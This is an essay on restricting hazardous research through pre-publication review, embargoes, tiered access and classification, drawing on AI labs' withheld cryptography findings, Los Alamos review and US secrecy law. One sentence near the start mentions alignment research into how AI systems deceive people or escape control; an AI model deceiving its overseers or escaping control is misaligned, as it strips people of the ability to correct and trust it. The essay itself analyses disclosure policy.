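# Pre-publication review, embargoes and tiered disclosure for sensitive research

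## How research is normally published, and where it can be restricted

Scientists normally publish in full so that others can check the work and build on it. Pre-publication review, embargoes and tiered disclosure are ways to limit who can read a result, or when, if the result is hazardous. A *hazardous result* is a finding, method, dataset or piece of code whose spread would make serious harm more likely. Many hazardous results come from *dual-use research*, which can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The danger is usually called an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

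On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The safety argument for this is strong, because a published method could help attackers while organisations are still moving to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027.

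The announcement also names no researcher, so whoever did the work has no paper and no public claim to *priority*, which is recognition as the first to find a result. Because the companies are withholding the exact discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell which team came first, or even whether the two teams found the same thing. Four months earlier, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described one attack on a newer digital signature scheme and another on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. The most visible difference between the two cases is that neither of these attacks affected any system in use.

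Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and some of it involves finding out how these systems deceive people or escape control. A joint AI project is a research organisation that several states, or states and companies together, run to develop advanced AI. Such a project would want to share its alignment research widely to improve safety, but some of that research could also help others build dangerous systems or defeat safeguards. The project's researchers would still need a public record of their work.

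### From notebook to citation

An ordinary result begins as entries in a notebook, or as code and logs on a server. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) borrows a comparison from the sociologist Robert Merton, describing the discovery at this stage as the scientist's private property. It is of little use to its owner, because nobody gains a reputation from unseen work. Scientists earn credit first by disclosing the discovery to other scientists, and then through validation, when those scientists judge whether it is correct and important.

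Vale and Hyman set four conditions for a proper disclosure. It should include all the data with a written interpretation, describe the methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, appear in a stable and widely recognised venue, and carry a date. Most restrictions break at least one of these conditions, and what a researcher loses depends largely on which one.

A hiring committee sees almost nothing of a candidate's research at the notebook stage. *Searching for the one* (Groll, 2017) describes a biology department at the University of Washington that typically receives 500 to 1,000 applications for a post. Each usually contains a CV, a publication list, two short statements and letters from leading researchers. The committee is likely to learn much about unpublished work only from the letters, and only if their writers are free to describe it.

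Next the researchers write a draft. Colleagues may read it for errors, and in a company or government laboratory a manager may have to approve it. Around this time the team also decides who will be listed as an author. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, does not allow authors to be added or removed after the abstract deadline, and does not accept AI agents or language models as authors.

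Many authors then post a *preprint*, a manuscript on a public server that has usually not yet been peer reviewed. The main server in computing is arXiv. These servers make only basic checks and typically post a paper within days. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom regarded preprinting as a norm in their field. They did it to be visible among a huge number of papers, to advance their careers, and to avoid being *scooped*, meaning that someone else publishes the same idea first.

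The date on a preprint gives its author some protection against being scooped. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* explains that several journal publishers do not count a rival paper against an author whose preprint appeared first. Under a related NeurIPS rule, reviewers in 2026 would generally not reject a submission because of similar work that appeared online after 1 March. A grace period like this helps an author whom a rival has beaten by a few weeks, but does little for one whose employer has held the paper back for a year.

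A preprint shows a committee what the applicant did and when, but it doesn't provide an outside assessment of the work, as peer review does. NeurIPS reviewers do not see the authors' names, and they may not share a submission or use its ideas before it is public. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, just under a quarter. Acceptance shows a committee that a paper passed that selection. The conference also expects authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, which is difficult when the method has to stay secret.

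In the life sciences, the review usually takes place at a journal, and publication can take from a few weeks to more than two years after submission. Computing relies mainly on conferences. In both systems, the name of the venue matters in its own right. *Why we publish where we do* (Niles, Schimanski and colleagues, 2020) surveyed academics at 55 institutions in the United States and Canada. Respondents thought that promotion and tenure committees most valued the total number of publications, the number per year and the recognition of the journal's name. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) found that 40% of research-intensive universities in the two countries mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term in their promotion documents. The impact factor measures how often a journal's articles are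 cited.

Citations come last, as other researchers repeat the work, extend it or correct it. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor across 121 countries. Research outputs figured in 97% of the policies and the number of publications in 61%. Citations were less common, appearing in 26% of institutions' own policies and 33% of national ones. A paper that few people cite can still help a career by adding to the publication count, which a paper that isn't public cannot do.

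Delaying publication is a greater disadvantage in AI than in slower fields. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) reports that arXiv submissions with computer science as their main subject rose by 36.5% in the first ten months of 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. It also reports that other researchers can overtake a language-model technique within a few months, often before it has gathered many citations. Hiring committees have long treated a strong paper as proof that its authors understand their field, but Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, argue that AI has made this proof easy to produce, above all in mathematics and the theoretical sciences. They cite a proposal from theoretical computer scientists that committees review at most three works per applicant and test depth of understanding in a blackboard talk. This might suit researchers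 with short publication lists, provided they are allowed to discuss their work.

### Where a restriction can act

Funders and laboratories can restrict research as early as the choice of project. A funder can decline to pay for a line of work, or a laboratory can move it to a secure team before there is anything to publish. Researchers who know about such restrictions from the start can at least decide whether to join.

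An employer or agency can insist on reading a draft, and may then ask for changes, delay publication, or limit the audience to named people. Timing matters because preprint servers generally keep papers permanently, so a restriction imposed after posting can do little more than discourage further copying. The time available before posting has been shrinking. One researcher whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed used to post papers after a conference had accepted them, but the main conference in that field has since dropped its rule against posting shortly before submission.

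Conferences are badly placed to catch a hazardous result. Reviewers at NeurIPS can refer a paper to an ethics committee, whose members may comment on it but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases, but by then it may have been on a public server for weeks.

Former employees can reveal research that an organisation has chosen not to publish, so secrecy terms in employment contracts usually outlast the job. Some employers also delay a departing researcher's move to a new job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses at Google's AI laboratory that kept some senior researchers on paid leave for up to a year before they could take another role. Such a clause gives the old employer a head start, whether or not the researcher knows anything hazardous.

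### The mechanisms and how they differ

Six mechanisms recur in the cases that follow. They overlap in practice, and people often use their names loosely.

| Mechanism | What it holds back | From whom | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review | The manuscript, until it passes | Everyone outside the review | Until the reviewer answers | The employer, funder or agency running the review |
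| Redaction | Specified details | All readers of the public paper | Often with no end date | Authors, editors or a reviewing body |
| Embargo | Usually the whole paper | Everyone outside the group that holds it | Until a set date or a stated condition | Usually the employer or the authors |
| Tiered access | The more hazardous parts | Anyone not cleared for them | Until someone moves them to a more open tier | The steward |
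| Nondisclosure by default | Everything | Everyone outside the organisation | Until someone decides to release it | The organisation |
| Classification | The information a government has marked | Anyone the government has not authorised | In the US, normally 10 years and up to 25 | An authorised official |

*Pre-publication review* is a safety check that a manuscript must pass before release, carried out by someone other than its authors. It is separate from peer review, which assesses whether a paper is correct and important. The outcome may be full release or any of the other measures in the table. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out a version for an international agreement to limit AI research. High-risk organisations would submit their results to a verification authority, which might use automated classifiers to reduce delays.

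*Redaction* means publishing a paper with specified details removed, as a US advisory board recommended in 2011 for two papers on H5N1 influenza. The public learns that the result exists and who found it, so the authors keep much of their claim to have found it first. But other scientists cannot repeat the work from the paper alone.

*Tiered access* sorts the parts of a result by hazard and gives each part only to the audience cleared for it. This requires a *steward*, the body that holds the restricted material and decides who may see it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes three tiers for evidence about the safety of advanced AI. Authors would publish whatever adds no material risk and show riskier material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even confidential review is not feasible, the evidence could stay closed,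 but the authors could not rely on it to claim, for instance, that a model's safeguards are adequate. This restriction seems fair to readers but may be hard on authors.

An *embargo* delays publication until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced neither a date nor a condition for releasing their cryptographic methods, so their decision to withhold them is not yet an embargo, although it could become one once enough of the internet has moved to the newer standards.

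Under *nondisclosure by default*, results stay internal unless someone decides to release them, whereas university researchers normally publish unless somebody objects. Someone therefore has to make the case for releasing each paper, and harmless work can go unpublished simply because nobody found the time.

*Classification* is a government's legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform system for the United States. To classify information, an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause, and must set a date or event for declassification. Exceptions to the usual time limits include the identity of human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify basic scientific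 research unless it clearly relates to national security. Cryptology is eligible for classification, but the order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A company's discovery therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not say that their discoveries are classified.

### Hazard, commercial advantage and embarrassment

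An organisation can use any of these mechanisms except classification, even for reasons unrelated to public safety. Google DeepMind is the best-known example in AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report from April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, so that competitors would not benefit from them. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

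The same report pointed to a less respectable motive. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relates former researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse. Avoiding embarrassment would explain that, but not their claim that the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company can also have several motives for withholding a single paper. A study of how to defeat a product's safeguards is hazardous while the flaw remains open, and it is also embarrassing to the developer and useful to rivals.

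Outsiders can't tell from a six-month hold why a paper was withheld, but the reason determines when the hold should end. A restriction based on hazard has no purpose once defenders have fixed the weakness, and one based on commercial advantage has none once competitors have caught up. A restriction meant to prevent embarrassment can last as long as the people responsible stay in their posts. Under the 2009 order, US officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Companies face no such rule when they restrict their own papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar rule for alignment research. A committee would have to state in writing who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale, and its members would sign the decision by name. This would make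 it hard for a company to honestly justify a restriction meant only to keep its lead.

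## When withholding a result reduces harm

An organisation that withholds a result because it is hazardous relies on five premises, even if nobody has written them down:

1. The result would help someone do serious harm.
2. Withholding it keeps it from that person for a useful length of time.
3. Defenders can use the time to prepare, or can learn of the result privately.
4. The loss to science is smaller than the harm avoided.
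5. Whoever makes the decision can judge all of this well enough.

### Would the result help anyone do harm?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm, three of which matter most for research papers. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details alone and sometimes needs only to learn that the thing is possible. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out an especially effective option among many that are already public, which saves an attacker the search. Redacting the data still leaves readers with the idea, and a clumsy attempt at secrecy can increase the risk, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable.

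Many scientists doubt that a paper helps an attacker much. In 2011 the virologist Vincent Racaniello told the science writer Carl Zimmer that one of the disputed H5N1 influenza papers would enable only more experiments. Most harmful projects also need skills, materials and money that a paper doesn't supply.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Different attackers fall in this zone for different parts of an AI paper. The central insight helps strong groups that nearly made the discovery themselves, the code helps weaker ones, and the trained model helps those who cannot afford to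 train their own. Racaniello's objection therefore works against a vague claim that a paper is dangerous, but not against a claim that specifies which attackers lack which part. These differences also suggest withholding the part that a likely attacker lacks and publishing the rest.

### How long does the secret last?

Withholding a result may do little good if other people will soon find the same thing. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a result is less dangerous to publish if attackers could discover it themselves. But they think researchers should ignore the prospect that another research group is about to publish, because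 every group could use that excuse. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

That is a sensible rule for a field, but a single organisation still needs to know how much time its embargo will buy. The answer depends on *independent rediscovery*, which is when others find a withheld result without having been told of it. Suppose this takes *m* months on average and is equally likely at any moment until it happens. The chance that nobody has rediscovered the result after *t* months is then e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over an embargo of *D* months gives the average time for which the result stays exclusive:

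exclusive months = m(1 − e^(−D/m))

| Average time to rediscovery | Exclusive time, 6-month embargo | Exclusive time, 12-month embargo | Chance that nobody rediscovers it within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 61% |
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 2.9 months | 14% |

However long an embargo lasts, it cannot keep a result exclusive for longer, on average, than it takes someone else to rediscover it. If rediscovery takes a year on average, extending an embargo from six months to twelve adds almost three months of exclusivity. If it takes three months, the same extension adds about eleven days but still delays publication by another six months.

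The best-known estimate of *m* for software flaws, from 2017, implies that they stay secret for a long time. CyberScoop reported that the think tank RAND had studied a stockpile of undisclosed flaws and estimated that others had found 0.87% of them after 90 days and 5.7% after a year. At a constant 5.7% a year, it would take an average of about 17 years for someone else to find a given flaw. The estimate was uncertain from the start. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could calculate the rate without knowing every flaw that every other party had found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND had measured how often flaws became public, whereas a foreign intelligence agency might find one and stay silent.

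AI tools have since made the old figure useless for many flaws. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, told a security mailing list that different groups were reporting the same flaw within a few days. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says to treat bugs found with AI help as public. Such bugs surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day", according to a passage from the new documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find and fix software flaws, describes a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported one flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended.

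These are mostly flaws that current tools find easily. A result that needs a rare experiment or an original idea may take others much longer to find. The formula also counts rediscovery by anyone, including careful researchers who would keep the secret, so an attacker may take longer than *m*. But it assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, which is too optimistic when thousands of people receive the same new model on the same day. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later. A company that makes a discovery with an unreleased model should therefore expect its head start to shrink sharply when comparable models come out.

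### Can defenders use the time?

A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws are also common and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well discover one without help. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the company has had time to prepare a fix.

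Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Researchers have been unable to make vaccines for some viruses. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch will stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

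*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from computer security, arguing that an active community of outside researchers makes products more robust and that these researchers do not go away when developers ignore them. This is persuasive for flaws that an AI developer can fix in its own product, but less so for weaknesses in human habits or biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase that advantage.

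If no defence is possible, delay is the only benefit of withholding a result. Withholding can still be worthwhile, for the same reason that a government would not have published uranium-enrichment research in the 1960s. But in such cases an embargo that ends on a fixed date only postpones the harm.

Where a defence is possible, it has to be in place before attackers can use the result. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of powerful AI models with the same constant-rate assumption. If defenders need *d* months on average to protect themselves and attackers need *m* months on average to get the capability by another route, the chance that defenders finish first never exceeds m/(m + d), however long the embargo. If defenders need four months, a six-month embargo gives them a 65% chance when attackers need twelve months and a 42% chance when attackers need three.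 In the second case, even a permanent embargo would raise the chance only to 43%.

Withholding a result can still reduce harm when AI speeds up research, because AI can speed up defence too. If *m* and *d* both halve, the upper limit stays the same, but so far discovery has sped up much more than repair. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, while in their sample the median time from a private report to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016. They found no sign yet that attacks were coming sooner after disclosure. An organisation that expects early rediscovery should therefore tell defenders at once and help them finish sooner, since a longer embargo will do little to reduce harm.

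Defenders can make good use of a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected large US firms early access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the study is better evidence that defenders found many flaws before attackers did than that attacks became rarer.

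A private head start also leaves some defenders out. Commey argues that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a capability. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal it or develop its own, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software can do neither. Secrecy can therefore delay defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. It still hinders less capable attackers. In Commey's simulations, strict control is the best policy in 38% of cases where misuse by these attackers does the most harm, and in 2.5% of cases where it does the least. Those percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but they illustrate why an organisation needs to decide which attackers it is trying to delay.

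### What does science lose?

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories out of their comparison. A result that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing for those reasons. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because society invests too little in producing and spreading knowledge. He also describes a *norm hazard*, in which researchers who allow themselves convenient exceptions may weaken the habit of truthful reporting that science depends on.

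Racaniello's more practical objection was that the best follow-up experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of the problem. A steward can send the details to recognised experts, but not to someone nobody has thought of. AI laboratories have a similar problem, because outside researchers may be the ones who notice a flaw in their safety methods.

The usual argument for withholding a result is that it can still be published later, whereas a published result cannot be recalled. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) make this point about AI laboratories in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that AI systems able to generate knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible, and suggests that unconditional openness may no longer be viable.

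Withholding a result is easier to reverse than publishing it, but this difference is easy to overstate. Publishing late cannot restore the experiments that others would have done in the meantime, or the job that the author failed to get. The argument for withholding because it can be reversed is strongest when the possible harm is very large and the delay is short, or when a steward can give most of the likely users access during the delay.

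### Can the decision-maker judge all this?

The people who decide whether to withhold a result are rarely neutral. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders in a culture of secrecy gain status from access to deeper secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat. University scientists have the opposite bias, since they are likely to think their own field deserves support. Neither group gets much feedback, because no one can observe the attacks or discoveries that secrecy prevented.

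Publishing everything also assumes something about the likely harm, so it doesn't avoid the need for judgement. It is better to make that judgement easier to check later. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which proposes signed decisions by a named committee, warns that without a set procedure an exception for hazardous results can become a cover for selective secrecy. Its committee would therefore keep a public log of each restriction, listing the kinds of material withheld and when the decision would be reviewed. This would stop a bad estimate of harm from lasting indefinitely, though it would not make the original estimate more accurate.

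### When several groups hold the same result

Even a group that judges well can fail to keep a result secret if others hold it too. Suppose ten groups have the same hazardous result and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. For *N* groups that each publish with probability *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The AI alignment company Conjecture applied similar reasoning to leaks by its own staff.

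*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful result can be published even when everyone means well. Each group that could publish it estimates the value of doing so, with some error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic group then in effect decides for all of them. In the late 1970s, for example, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was itself harmful, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

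The 65% figure assumes that the groups decide independently. If they shared their reasoning and always reached the same decision, the risk would remain 10%. Rediscovery makes such coordination difficult, because each new finder could publish and may not know that the others exist. A group can still allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before it publishes. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the best threshold nearly doubles when the number of groups rises from two to four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse mainly affects groups that ignore it. Groups that can communicate safely could instead hold a majority vote and abide by it.

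*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have often been right, and draws on Bostrom and colleagues' own discussion of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past scholars may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. What the dissenter releases also matters. Ellsberg exposed how a government had conducted a war, and a rule against publishing hazardous methods need not stop anyone from reporting misconduct.

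Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, in which harmless work is withheld. If any of ten members can block a paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless one for a hazardous one, a harmless paper has a 65% chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A joint AI project that gave every member state a veto could suppress much of its harmless work. If blocking a paper took six of the ten votes, the chance of wrongly stopping it would fall to about one in 7,000. Real members would share advisers and political pressures, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and the chance would be higher than one in 7,000.

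## Review before publication at national laboratories and security agencies

At the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, trained reviewers check manuscripts against written guides to what information is classified. Some other laboratories that the department funds have less strict rules. For example, under Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, authors review their own publications, although a division director can add further checks.

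### One manuscript at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, anyone who writes about a potentially classified subject, whether a student or a manager, must send the document to a *derivative classifier*, a reviewer who applies secrecy decisions that the government has already made (Sinkula, 2018, *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). All scientific work meant for the public must go through classification review before staff submit it to a journal (Muenchausen, Badura and colleagues, 2019, *What is IP and why should you care?*). Only papers in a *designated unclassified subject area*, a field listed in advance as unclassified, can skip the laboratory's Classification Office.

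The author uploads the manuscript to an online system and fills in a form stating who paid for the work, who will read it and whether any of it could be patented. *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021) explains the form to staff. The author also names a derivative classifier and a line manager, who must be different people, and may give them a deadline.

Derivative classifiers at Los Alamos are nearly always senior scientists or engineers. *Protecting the enterprise* (Del Mauro, 2023) describes them as volunteers from across the laboratory. Each must hold a high-level security clearance, be nominated by a manager and pass a test on classification. They attend a refresher course every year, take another test every two years, and may review only subjects for which they have written authority.

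The classifier compares the manuscript with a *classification guide*, which lists particular pieces of information and gives each a level: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The classifier must also consider the facts in combination, because two unclassified facts can reveal classified information when they appear together, and a large set of unclassified facts can become classified because someone has selected and arranged them usefully. If the paper contains classified information, the author can delete it and ask the classifier to check the new version. This is easiest with a draft, because once the laboratory has a final classified version, removing the classified information requires approval from two reviewers.

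Classification is only one of the checks. Muenchausen and colleagues urged staff to report an invention before publishing it, since publication can forfeit patent rights in many countries. Export-control law also restricts some unclassified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories for DOE, warns in its guidance that authors can mistake controlled military technology for ordinary basic research. It calls for a formal export-control review of any document that might contain such technology.

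After the classifier and the manager have finished, the Classification Office at Los Alamos National Laboratory does its own review and assigns a release number beginning with LA-UR. The laboratory's *What are LA-URs?* explains that a numbered report is sometimes the only publication of a piece of research, and that other researchers can cite it by its number. Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, issued its numbers only after authors had dealt with the reviewers' corrections, according to its *Guide to Preparing SAND Reports and Other Communication Products* (2007).

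An author who disagrees with a decision can discuss it with the classifier and then take it to the Classification Office. The author can also send a written challenge to DOE's Office of Classification in Washington, either through NNSA or directly. The Los Alamos handbook states that nobody will suffer retribution for a challenge, but James Doyle, an analyst there, alleged that his 2014 firing was linked to an article that the laboratory had cleared and later classified.

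Routine reviews can be quick. Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide to Completing Sandia's Review & Approval Online Form* (2007) asked student interns to submit their work by 23 July, ten days before a symposium on 2 August. In *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), the National Research Council reports hearing that an experienced reviewer could check about 200 pages a day when deciding whether to declassify old documents. At that rate a 20-page paper would take less than an hour, so most of the interns' ten days was probably waiting.

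### Restricted Data and controlled nuclear information

Most US government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. Nuclear secrets are different. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created the current definition of *Restricted Data*, which covers all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
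- the use of that material to produce energy

The National Research Council explained that the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists. This applies even if the person who produced it has never worked for the government. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

In 1979 the government tried to use this rule to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so higher courts never decided whether the rule can bind people who work out a secret for themselves. The rule is easier to enforce inside a laboratory, because employees have accepted secrecy as a condition of their work. It also protects a dangerous result during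 the days or weeks before any official hears of it.

A drawback of the legal definition of Restricted Data is that it covers a great deal of harmless science until officials declassify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it easier to share nuclear information with industry, and by 1995 the Department of Energy had declassified information on civil power reactors and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel. Once officials have properly declassified Restricted Data, they cannot reclassify it, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

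A paper that contains no classified information can still be unsuitable for publication. In 1981, at DOE's request, Congress created the category *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* for sensitive information that the department could not legally classify. It covers the physical security of nuclear facilities, among other things. By 1995, according to the National Research Council, DOE was also applying it to technology that could help another country build nuclear weapons. Only a reviewer with an authority separate from the authority to classify can decide whether a paper contains such information. At Los Alamos all of these reviewers are also derivative classifiers, so one person can often make both decisions.

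### The size of the rulebook

The Department of Energy (2022) reviewed its guidance and counted 128 classification guides. Of these, 88 contained a total of 3,374 topics on national security information, which officials classify under a presidential order. That total excludes topics on Restricted Data. No one can master all of this guidance, and even a headquarters classifier with a broad remit has to pass more than 30 tests on nearly 50 guides.

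The National Research Council believed that experts who knew which parts of their field were secret often marked documents without consulting the classification guides in detail. The Los Alamos handbook allows only classifiers to possess the guides, so authors can't check them. Some guides are classified because a precise list of what a country wants to hide is useful to its enemies. Authors who want to avoid secrets therefore have to ask a classifier early, preferably before they build a paper around a result they can't publish.

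### NSDD-189 and university research

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and some wanted to control unclassified papers. In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made classification the means of restricting federally funded *fundamental research*. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report such research when it is unclassified, unless a statute allows it. The directive also told agencies to decide whether classification was appropriate before awarding a grant.

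The directive protects researchers in two ways. An official who wants to suppress a paper must use a formal system with defined levels and limits, and cannot just pressure the author. Researchers also learn at the start whether a project is likely to be secret. But the directive does not override export-control law or the rules on controlled nuclear information, because both rest on statutes. It also does not cover research that companies fund themselves.

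Another gap comes from the definition of fundamental research, which covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) tells staff in its training material that research loses this status if they accept limits on publication, such as a nondisclosure agreement. A sponsor may review a paper in advance, but research that needs the sponsor's approval before publication no longer counts as fundamental. A university that gives up its right to publish can therefore lose the directive's protection even if no one has classified the research. It may then need export licences before foreign students can work on the project.

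### Lifelong review for intelligence staff

Laboratory review mostly depends on the document, but intelligence agencies also impose a lifelong duty on individuals. Staff who receive access to intelligence sign an agreement to submit their later writing for review. The Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* sets out the rules for people whose access to intelligence the department has sponsored. They must submit anything intended for the public that might draw on classified intelligence, including novels, scholarly papers, social media posts and résumés, but books about gardening are exempt.

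The Supreme Court upheld this kind of agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The court still ruled that Snepp had breached his position of trust, and it awarded the government all his profits from the book. The six-justice majority decided the case without hearing oral argument. Because the penalty was for skipping the review, it can apply even when a book contains nothing classified.

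In 2019 five former officials challenged the system in a case that became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules were too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. One of them, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, had waited almost a year for the agency to clear a book. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, relying heavily on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

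DOE's intelligence office tells authors to allow up to 30 days for an ordinary submission and 90 for a long one. If it has to consult another agency, that agency has 15 days to reply. Authors have 60 days to appeal a denial. The office accepts only complete, final manuscripts, which makes the wait worse for academics. They cannot have a draft cleared while they finish the analysis, and they may have to resubmit the paper if a journal's reviewers ask for substantial changes.

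A lifelong duty to submit writing for review offers limited protection once a text is circulating. In June 2020 the government asked a judge to stop the release of a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser. The judge thought Bolton had probably disclosed classified information, but refused because so many copies had already reached booksellers and journalists. Taking an author's profits may deter other former officials from skipping review, but it doesn't make the information secret again.

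### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had no contracts with most of the academics who began publishing important work on cryptography in the 1970s. Its early attempts to restrain them went badly. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing such papers might break export law. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests.

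The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group that included mathematicians and computer scientists. In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency would ask for changes if it saw a danger. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that the restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

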